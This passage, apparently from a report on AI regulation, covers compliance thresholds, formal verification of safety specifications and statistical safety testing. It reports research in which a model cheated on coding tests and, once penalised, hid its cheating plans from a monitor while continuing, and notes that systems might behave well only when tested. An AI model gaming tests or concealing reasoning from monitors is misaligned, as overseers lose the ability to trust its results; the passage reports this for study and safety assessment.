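Suppose the provider claims 95 percent, tolerates a drop of 5 points and has a floor of 85 percent. The threshold is 90 percent, so a system that scores 88 percent fails. If the provider had tolerated a drop of 15 points, the threshold would have been 85 percent and the same system would have passed. It would also have passed if the provider had claimed only 90 percent, so a provider can lower the threshold by claiming less.

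The software also checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor. The formula already guarantees this, so the check can catch only a threshold that someone entered by hand or calculated wrongly. The floor is what protects the public, but a provider that picks the benchmark has some choice over the floor too.

The method's main strength is that it records each number with its source. An assessor can ask why the provider tolerates a 15-point drop, which would be much harder if the code contained only the number 85. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the numbers currently rest on expert judgement.

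They also needed a stand-in measure for bias in open-ended text. They send a chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail about the user such as age or income, and compare eight features of the replies. These include how cautious the advice is, how strongly it recommends something and how often it gives figures. The system passes only if none of the eight shows a statistically significant difference. With 500 queries, a financial advice chatbot failed on three features, most strongly on caution and strength of recommendation.

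Some of those differences may have been appropriate. A 64-year-old who asks about investing a pension should probably hear more about risk than a 25-year-old. A provider could also easily exploit the pass condition by asking fewer questions, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. The rule therefore needs a minimum sample size and a limit on the size of the difference.

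On this chatbot, the checks reproduced all eight findings of a manual audit and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. But Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and agreement with one audit team cannot show that the thresholds are legally correct.

### Benchmark scores as compliance scores

In an earlier project, COMPL-AI, researchers in Switzerland and Bulgaria turned the Act's broad principles into technical requirements for language models and matched these with existing benchmarks in 2024. For example, they used a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions as part of the evidence on accuracy. Tao and colleagues later included COMPL-AI in their study of compliance checkers and describe it as returning "compliance scores".

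The mapping let researchers compare models on the same tests and showed that some principles had few good benchmarks. But a score of 0.8 does not mean that a model meets 80 percent of its legal duties, and no authority had set a pass mark for compliance. Models now get nearly everything right on several popular tests from that period, so those tests can no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones. Later work such as Paul and Nandy's adds pass marks, but the provider still has to defend them.

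### When people aim at the measure

A measure that tracks a property well can stop doing so once someone has a reason to improve the measure alone. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. With AI systems it can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, because training pushes a model towards whatever the developer rewards.

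In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included its plan to cheat, which a second model could spot. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model largely stopped writing them down but continued to cheat.

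If a safety rule had capped the share of reasoning records that mention cheating, the penalised model would have met the cap more easily while being harder to supervise. A developer can guard against this by keeping the measure out of training and checking what the model does as well as what it writes. An assessor can hold back some test questions, or replace them regularly, so that developers cannot train on them.

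### When to use a number and how to revise it

A numerical threshold is easy to apply, like the rules that Kaplow described, and it treats large and small companies alike. It also lets a company find out whether a duty applies before it spends the money. This matters most when the decision must come early, as with notification before training.

A number is a poor choice when a provider can easily change the measure without changing the property, or when an average would hide the many forms a harm takes. Critics also object that numbers suggest false precision, which is fair for a compute estimate with two significant figures and a 30 percent margin. But the word "appropriate" is no more precise, and an opponent can at least see what to dispute in a number.

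The best compromise is often to have the threshold trigger a duty to investigate, notify or explain, and to let people argue about cases near it. The EU's presumption works roughly this way. This takes more work than a fixed rule because someone has to read the arguments, and the work grows as more models exceed an old threshold.

To help keep a threshold from going out of date, regulators can set a review date, tie the threshold to a published index or define it relative to the leading models. A relative threshold stays current, but a company may not know whether its model crosses it until competitors release theirs. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks "when necessary", so someone has to decide when a change is necessary. A fixed date would make a review harder to put off.

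A provider also has to decide when to measure again. The financial chatbot in Paul and Nandy's study drew its answers from a library of documents that its operators rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, its rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent, although nobody had changed the model. The chatbot would have met a 5 percent limit at the start but exceeded it by the end. Paul and Nandy's software therefore compares the library with the version the provider last assessed and requires a new assessment when the two differ.

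## Proving that a system meets a safety specification

Once someone has chosen a measure and a threshold, engineers have to show that the system meets the threshold. Tests cover only the cases that someone runs, while a formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows, including cases nobody thought of. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model describes it accurately.

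### What a proof needs

Take the earlier example of a controller that must cut power to a robot arm within 200 milliseconds whenever a person crosses the safety line. To prove that it does, engineers need a model of the system, which here means the controller's code and timing. They also need an *environment model*, a formal description of the surroundings, including how the sensor behaves. The third ingredient is the specification, written as a formula, and the last is a *verifier*, a program that checks the proof. If $S$ is the system, $E$ the set of situations that the environment model allows and $\varphi$ the specification, the result has the form

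$$\text{for every } e \in E,\ S \text{ running in } e \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

In words: in every situation the model allows, the specification holds. Any of the four parts can let the engineers down.

| Part | In the example | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System model | The controller's code and timing | The factory installs a different version |
| Environment model | The sensor reports every 10 milliseconds | Dust blocks the sensor |
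| Specification | Power is off within 200 milliseconds | The arm keeps swinging after the power is off |
| Verifier | A program that checks each step of the proof | A bug lets an invalid step through |

The environment model is usually the hardest part to get right. If it leaves out dust, the proof does not cover a dusty factory. If it lets the sensor fail at any moment, no controller can meet the specification. It can also contradict itself, for example by requiring the sensor to report every 10 milliseconds and also to stay silent during maintenance. No situation then satisfies the model during maintenance, so any claim about maintenance is trivially true and even a useless controller passes. Engineers guard against this by having the verification tool produce at least one example of each kind of situation they care about.

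The verifier is less of a worry because proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean check every step of a proof with a small core program called the kernel. An engineer who trusts the kernel does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which matters now that language models write many proofs.

### From "sufficient distance" to a formula

Traffic law shows how much a legal phrase can change on its way to a specification. German road traffic regulations require a driver to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Deontic logic can mark this as a duty, but engineers also need to say when each condition must hold as the car drives along. For that they use *temporal logic*, which has four main operators:

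- $G\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds at every moment. The car never exceeds the speed limit.
- $F\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds at some moment. A car waiting at a junction gets across in the end.
- $X\,p$ ("next"): $p$ holds at the next time step.
- $p\,U\,q$ ("until"): $p$ holds until $q$ does, and $q$ does happen. The car stays behind the line until the light turns green.

Traffic rules mostly use the temporal operator "always". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which describes dangerous situations instead of rules, relies more on "eventually" and "until".

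*SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking the driving decisions of a language model, uses the distance rule as an example. In simplified form, the rule is

$$G\,(\text{a vehicle is ahead} \rightarrow \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}})$$

where

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the rear car, $t$ its reaction time and $b$ its strongest braking, while $v_o$ and $b_o$ are the speed and strongest braking of the front vehicle. The first two terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance the front vehicle travels while stopping, which the rear car can also use.

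Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the rear car takes one second to react, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The two braking distances cancel:

$$30 + \frac{900}{16} - \frac{900}{16} = 30 \text{ metres}$$

If the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn, the result is

$$30 + \frac{900}{12} - \frac{900}{16} = 48.75 \text{ metres}$$

A car 40 metres behind another therefore complies on the first assumption and breaks the rule on the second. The reaction time matters as much. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds would need only 9 metres on the equal-braking assumption, a gap that would alarm most people in the car ahead. German drivers learn a cruder rule, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 metres at this speed. The regulation contains none of these numbers, so whoever chooses the braking and reaction values decides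 much of what the duty means. The regulation's word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions, but the formula omits it.

The formula can also give a wrong answer when it is applied outside the cases it suits. Suppose both vehicles are again travelling at 30 m/s, but the front one is a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² while the car behind brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of −26.25 metres, which would mean that any gap is safe. But in the two seconds after the lorry starts braking, the car covers 56 metres and the lorry 52, so a car that started 3 metres behind would hit it. The formula misses this because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, and here they come closest while both are still moving. A car could therefore crash despite a valid proof that it always obeys the formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recounts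 how Rizaldi and Althoff dealt with this danger by proving a version of the safe-distance condition correct in a theorem prover.

The best-known formalization of these rules is *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer et al., 2020). It draws on the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and tests its formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Unlike the simple version above, its distance rule allows a driver a short time to restore the gap after another car cuts in, since the driver behind did not cause the gap to shrink. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions a similar project for dual carriageways, also evaluated on a public dataset.

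Recorded traffic is a good way to find exceptions missing from a specification, but it can't show what the law requires, because many drivers follow too closely. Checking a recording also doesn't prove that a car meets the specification. A proof has to cover every way the vehicle ahead might behave within the model, not just what happened on one stretch of road.

Some versions of temporal logic return a margin instead of a yes or no. The car 40 metres behind has a margin of 10 metres if the cars brake equally and −8.75 metres if its tyres are worn. A margin is more useful to an engineer, and it also lets a regulator see how much the result depends on the assumed braking.

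### Proving limits on a neural network

The software that steers an automated car usually includes a neural network, which has no readable rules for a verifier to follow. But a network is still a mathematical function, so a verifier can calculate limits on its output. Consider a tiny one with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

$$y = \max(0,\ a - b) + \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

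Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 0.3.

The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. The difference $a - b$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron outputs at most 0.2. The quantity $a + b - 1$ has the same range, so the second neuron also outputs at most 0.2. Adding the two limits gives 0.4, which is too high to prove the specification.

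The specification is still true. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when $b$ is 0.4, and the second only when $b$ is 0.6, so they can't both reach it at once, and the real maximum is 0.2. Interval bounds miss this because the method allows the two appearances of $b$ to take different values. The method is *sound*, meaning that it never proves anything false, but *incomplete*, meaning that it fails to prove some things that are true, so an engineer learns nothing about whether the system is safe when a proof fails.

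A verifier can do better by *branching*, which means splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one. Here it splits the range of $b$ at 0.5:

| Range of $b$ | First neuron, at most | Second neuron, at most | $y$, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Every possible $b$ falls in one of the two rows, so $y$ is at most 0.3, which completes the proof. With $n$ equal pieces, the upper bound on $y$ is $0.2 + 0.2/n$. Proving that $y$ stays below 0.25 takes at least five pieces, and proving that it is at most 0.21 takes at least 20.

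The verifier can also branch on whether each neuron is on. If both are on, $b$ cancels out and $y = 2a - 1$, which is at most 0.2. If only one is on, $y$ is again at most 0.2, and if neither is on, $y$ is zero. These four cases give the exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools therefore use quick bounds to rule out most cases and branch only where the bounds are too loose.

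The annual VNN-COMP contest gives a sense of how large a network these proofs can cover. Its 2023 and 2024 benchmarks included small networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each, and an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The classifier's size somewhat overstates the field's progress, because the tools only had to show that slight changes to a particular image would not change its label. That is a far narrower claim than a limit over every possible image. Leading language models are thousands of times larger than the classifier.

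Writing the specification is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The collision-avoidance networks take in distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the system does not advise that the way is clear". Nobody can write a comparable formula for "if there is a pedestrian in the picture", because no one has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Verifiers therefore usually prove *local robustness*, which means that for a given image $x$, the network gives the same label to every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. This is relevant to the AI Act's duty to resist manipulated inputs. But if the network mislabels $x$, the proof only shows that it mislabels the neighbouring images too. Fog also changes a picture by much more than any $\varepsilon$ that current tools can handle.

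### Proving the safeguards around a network

One way around these limits is to leave the network unverified and prove something about the software that surrounds it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes systems made of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. In a car, the network would propose each action, the monitor would calculate whether the gap would stay above the safe distance, and the backup controller would brake if it would not. The network's size no longer matters because the proof holds whatever the network proposes.

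The car sometimes brakes when a good driver would not, because the monitor must allow for the worst the vehicle ahead could do. The monitor also needs a measurement of the gap between the two vehicles. If another neural network estimates that gap from camera images, the proof holds only while the estimates are accurate, and ensuring their accuracy becomes the hard problem.

Monitors, access controls and logging systems are ordinary software, and proving properties of such software now takes much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).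 In the 2000s, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel alone had taken about 20 person-years.

The researchers began with *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a specification that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The project covered 239 tests this way. A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, but no fuzzer could try even all the 20-byte ones.

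OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A failed proof attempt is often useful because the step that cannot be proved tends to show where the bug is.

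The proofs cover only the functions that the fuzz tests reach, so a bug elsewhere in a library could remain. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and laptops use other processors, and compiling the same source code for one of those produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover. The specification also requires little. A library that unpacks a medical image without crashing but swaps its left and right sides would satisfy it. OpenNET describes a stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format.

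Other teams are filling some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Like Anthropic's proof, it covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

Errors that remain after a program is proved correct tend to be in the software the proof relies on or in cases the specification leaves out. The developers of lean-zip, a small compression program, had proved that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original data, for any file under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes how a Claude agent attacked the program with 105 million fuzzing runs over a weekend. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the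 proof assumed to be correct. It also found a separate way to make lean-zip stop working. This second problem lay outside the specification, which covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, although an attacker can send it other files.

Sometimes a proof about the model doesn't hold for the code. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, about the blockchain company's own software, gives an example in which developers proved a design correct but the implementation then departed from it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They have an interest in this view because they sell verification services, but the bugs in lean-zip support it.

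### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the method from particular programs to the effects of powerful AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer should have to supply a *world model*, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a large-scale environment model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible. The specification says which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit. This evidence could be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

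Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proving that AI systems are safe mainly because testing is weak. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and failures became rare once engineers understood the theory.

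The main objection to proving AI systems safe is that nobody can model a society or a human body as well as engineers can model a bridge, where steel and gravity behave predictably. Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He pointed out that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world also needs an accurate model and accurate measurements to put into it. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps design a pathogen, involve biology that no one can simulate in enough detail.

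Defenders reply that a model does not have to be complete to be useful. The safe-distance rule, for example, ignores the other driver's intentions and assumes the hardest possible braking. Nora Ammann made a similar argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and stressed applications in limited domains over a single model of everything. This is a good answer for power grids and railway signals. But for an AI that talks to millions of people about any subject, a cautious model would have to allow for almost any reaction, and would therefore rule out almost any reply. Restricting powerful AI to domains that people can model might be wise, but a proof cannot make developers accept the restriction.

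Specifying harm raises a different problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalize, and suggest using definitions for particular settings or several specifications at once. One approach in Ammann's plan compares the AI with doing nothing. If $p_{\text{act}}$ is the probability of a harmful outcome when the system acts, $p_0$ the probability when it does nothing, and $\delta$ a small allowance, the specification is

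$$p_{\text{act}} \le p_0 + \delta$$

A specification that compares outcomes with what would have happened without the system handles surgery well, since a patient who would probably have died anyway may reasonably accept a risky operation. But a hospital monitor that never raises an alarm also passes, because its patients fare exactly as they would have without it. A designer could fix this by comparing the monitor with an attentive nurse, but would then have to specify how attentive. Using several specifications catches more mistakes, but not a harm that all of them leave out.

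### The UK programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that powerful AI should act on the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify its proposals. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in areas such as energy and supply chains, and to build agreement that developers should deploy AI only in this way.

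Much of that has changed. In November 2025 the agency cancelled a planned phase to train specialised AI for the job. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in an interview that month with ARIA (2025) that general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's plan moves the £18 million set aside for that phase to software tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a second round of funding for physical systems and will concentrate on cybersecurity first, though existing projects could finish. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's later *Funded projects* page shows cybersecurity funding still open and about a dozen of the theory projects still active.

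ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and has also dropped its earlier assumption that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. International agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to AI instead. These changes don't refute the 2024 proposal, but they move the programme towards problems that proof already suits. The critics' objection about environment models is weakest in cybersecurity, because a processor has a published description of what each instruction does, while a city's power demand has no equivalent.

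### Which obligations suit proof

An obligation is suited to proof when someone can write it as a formula about a system whose environment is simple enough to model. Several duties in the AI Act have at least one part that meets these conditions.

| Duty | Possible specification | Prospects for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for at least six months | The software never deletes a log earlier | Good, though a disk can still fail |
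| Let a person stop the system | It sends no commands more than $t$ seconds after someone presses "stop" | Good, once someone has chosen $t$ |
| Resist manipulated inputs | Small changes to an input do not change the result | Possible for modest networks and small changes |
| Achieve "appropriate" accuracy | The error rate in real use stays below a limit | Poor, because it depends on what users will do; statistical tests suit it better |
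| Leave only acceptable risk | No accepted formula | None for the duty as a whole |

Duties on the provider's own conduct are not in the table, because records settle them.

The last row covers phrases such as "no unacceptable risk". Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", so the Act itself requires a judgement. To turn this into a formula, someone would have to list the harms that count, choose what to compare them with and set a limit for each. Aviation regulators have done this for catastrophic failures, which their rules require to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, they interpret this as about one per billion flight hours. This works because engineers can list the ways an aircraft's parts fail and have decades of data on how often each failure occurs.

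Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can still prove narrower claims, for example that an automated laboratory will never synthesise a DNA sequence on a list of known dangers. People still have to decide how to judge the risk from a sequence not on the list, and who approves the list.

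## Testing a safety requirement statistically

A tester can sample a chatbot's replies and work out how high its failure rate could plausibly be, although nobody can prove how it will answer every user. Suppose a provider has committed to keeping harmful replies to at most 0.1 percent of uses, and an assessor wants 95 percent confidence before accepting that the chatbot stays within this limit.

### What to settle before testing

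A tester should fix the whole plan in advance, not just the threshold that Article 9 requires, because someone who has seen the results can usually define failure so that the system passes.

| Decision | In the example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A reply that two trained reviewers judge likely to cause serious harm |
| Population of uses | Every reply to a user in the EU during an ordinary month |
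| Tolerated rate | 0.1% of replies |
| Confidence level | 95%, so a system at or over the limit passes at most 5% of the time |
| Burden of proof | The provider must show that the rate is below the limit |
| Sample | 2,995 prompts drawn independently and at random from that population |
| Stopping rule | Run them all, and pass the system only if no reply is harmful |

A limit on the failure rate needs a unit, such as replies or conversations, as well as a percentage. If conversations contain 20 replies each and failures are independent, a chatbot that fails in 0.1 percent of replies fails in about 2 percent of conversations.

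Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the tolerated rate and the range of inputs before testing starts. They regard the rate as a value judgement, like a speed limit, and want it on record where people can dispute it.

When test results are unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the tolerated level. The system passes only if its results would be unlikely under that assumption. If a regulator instead had to prove that the chatbot breaks the limit, it would need at least seven harmful replies in 2,995 tests to reach 95 percent confidence. With one to six harmful replies, neither side can prove its case, so the chatbot fails if compliance must be proved and passes if a breach must be proved.

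### Where the 2,995 comes from

If the chatbot gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, it gets through one test cleanly with probability $1 - p$ and through $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants a chatbot at the limit to have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

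so the test needs 2,995 prompts. A handy approximation is three divided by the tolerated rate.

This test is cheap, but it fails many good systems. A chatbot whose true rate is half the limit has only a $0.9995^{2995}$, or 22 percent, chance of passing. The assessor can improve those odds by allowing some failures in a larger sample:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% | Passes if it is 0.05% | Passes if it is 0.01% |
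|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 12 | About 19,440 | 5% | 82% | Over 99% |

A test's *power* is its chance of passing a system that should pass. All three designs protect the public equally well against a chatbot at the limit, so the extra 16,000 or so tests mainly benefit providers of good systems. A provider might reasonably pay for them, or build a chatbot far enough below the limit that the extra tests are unnecessary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also plans for a true rate of about half the limit and caps both kinds of error before choosing the sample size.

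A test with no statistical power can look safe because it never gives a false assurance. The procedure in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gave no assurances in its trials, so it gave no false ones, and it missed its target of an 80 percent certification rate.

### Tests that resemble each other

The calculation assumes independent tests, but test writers often take one scenario and vary the wording. A chatbot that mishandles a question about mixing two medicines will probably mishandle it in several phrasings. A tester therefore learns less from ten phrasings of one question than from ten unrelated questions.

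Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the variants fail independently and 1 if they all pass or fail together. With $m$ variants of each scenario, $n$ tests are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 300 scenarios with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.3, this gives $3000 / 3.7 \approx 811$. A clean record on 811 independent tests shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.37 percent, nearly four times the limit. The tester would need about 11,100 such variants, or 2,995 separate scenarios with one prompt each, to support the original claim. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests of similar systems.

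Agents raise a related difficulty, because an agent that fails can often try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators often start the agent at the beginning of each step and check whether it completes that step.

Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. This record is still consistent with a success rate of almost 9 percent per step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. In that case, the record supports the claim that the risk of the agent completing the task is at most 1 percent over up to 169 attempts, where each try at a single step counts as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record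 supports the same claim for only up to ten attempts. Both limits are at 97.5 percent confidence. A developer who reports "no successes in 40 tries" also has to say how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Even this analysis assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the tests indicated. Suppose an agent finds a trick in one run out of 100 that gets it through every step. Each step tested alone would show a 1 percent success rate. Multiplying the rates for a two-step task gives one in 10,000, but the agent would finish once in 100 runs.

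### Mistakes by the grader

Two reviewers can't easily read 19,000 replies, so testers often have a language model grade them. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful replies, a clean record of 2,995 tests shows that the rate of *detected* harm is below 0.1 percent. The true rate could be as high as

$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.8} = 0.125\%$$

The tester can compensate by running 3,744 tests, provided the grader misses only a fifth of harmful replies. If that miss rate was estimated from a trial in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known harmful replies, the true rate could plausibly be as high as a third, which would put the bound near 0.15 percent.

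False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues convert the tolerated rate $\alpha$ into a limit on the share of replies that the grader flags:

$$\alpha' = f + (s - f)\,\alpha$$

where $s$ is the share of harmful replies it catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. If $s$ is 80 percent and $f$ is 1 percent, the grader flags 1 percent of replies from a perfectly safe chatbot and 1.079 percent from one at the limit. Telling the two apart would require about 60,000 human labels just to measure $f$ precisely enough. It's much easier to have people review every flagged reply, which in 3,000 tests of a safe chatbot would mean about 30.

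The method works better for common failures. Feng and colleagues caution that their approximations may become unreliable for rare ones, which include most of the failures that matter for safety. In one simulation, with a tolerated failure rate of 25 percent, they used 100 human labels to calibrate a grader that then marked 10,000 replies. They also tried the method on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and one of chatbot replies. The method kept false passes at about 5 percent. With a good grader, it also failed fewer acceptable systems than a test using the human labels alone, though an existing method that combines human and AI labels usually did better.

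*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the grader and the system. Both corrections depend on the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the reviewers make mistakes, the tester measures how often the grader agrees with the reviewers rather than how often it is right. A tester also can't assume that a grader calibrated on one agent will have the same error rates on another, because those rates can depend on the kind of transcript it reads, according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026).

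When testers don't know how many cases a grader misses, they can at least report the direction of the error. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and checked the model against examples people had found. The institute describes the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### Looking at the results early

Suppose one of the chatbot's first 2,995 replies is harmful. The tester could extend the test to 4,740 replies, which allows one harmful reply, and pass the chatbot if there are no more. Each test alone has a 5 percent risk of passing a chatbot exactly at the limit, but having two chances to pass raises the overall risk to 7.6 percent. A third chance, with two harmful replies allowed in about 6,300, raises it to 9.4 percent. A tester who kept extending the test in this way would eventually pass any chatbot exactly at the limit. Drawing a new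 sample after each failed test is worse, since five attempts give a 23 percent chance of at least one false pass.

Sequential methods allow for repeated looks. One version treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with £1 and bets that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Each harmless reply multiplies the pot by

$$\frac{1 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.001} \approx 1.0005$$

and each harmful one halves it. For a chatbot exactly at the limit, these gains and losses balance on average, and for a worse one the tester loses money on average. The chance that the pot *ever* reaches £20 is then at most one in 20, so the tester can check it after every reply and stop as soon as it gets there.

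If there are no harmful replies, the pot reaches £20 after 5,987 tests. Each harmful reply adds about 1,385 tests, so a chatbot whose rate of harmful replies is half the limit needs about 19,500 on average. The simple test that allows no failures is an extreme form of the same bet, in which the tester stakes the whole pot on each reply being harmless. The pot then reaches £20 after 2,995 tests, but a single harmful reply empties it.

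Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if an evaluation stops when the interval looks good enough, as *CELEUS* (2026) warns. Sequential methods remain valid under this kind of stopping, so they also suit monitoring after release, which has no natural end date. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) reviews several such methods.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let the auditor choose each case based on earlier results. They audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. They set a minimum of 83 percent for every sizeable group of cases. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak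 categories and needed fewer annotated cases than auditors with fixed plans to show that the system fell short. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 cases.

Finding a weakness is much easier than ruling one out. In the same simulations, auditors who followed fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness, because they rarely looked where it was. A provider can't estimate the overall failure rate from a sample chosen to find faults, so it needs a random sample to test the 0.1 percent claim and a targeted search to find hidden weaknesses.

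### Rare disasters

If the tolerated rate is one in a million, the formula requires about three million clean trials. At 30 seconds a reply, a single reviewer would need about 12 years of full-time work to read them. Yet even this rate matters in deployment, because it produces a thousand failures per billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

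Researchers have tried several ways to learn more from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, then uses the trend among the worst 1 percent and 0.1 percent of queries to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce one. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour, but they can change with the set of test queries.

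*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model, collects its harmful replies and calculates how likely the original model is to produce each one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies once in 100 tries, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then one in a million, and the tester needs only a few thousand samples. But the estimate leaves out any harm that the unsafe version never produces.

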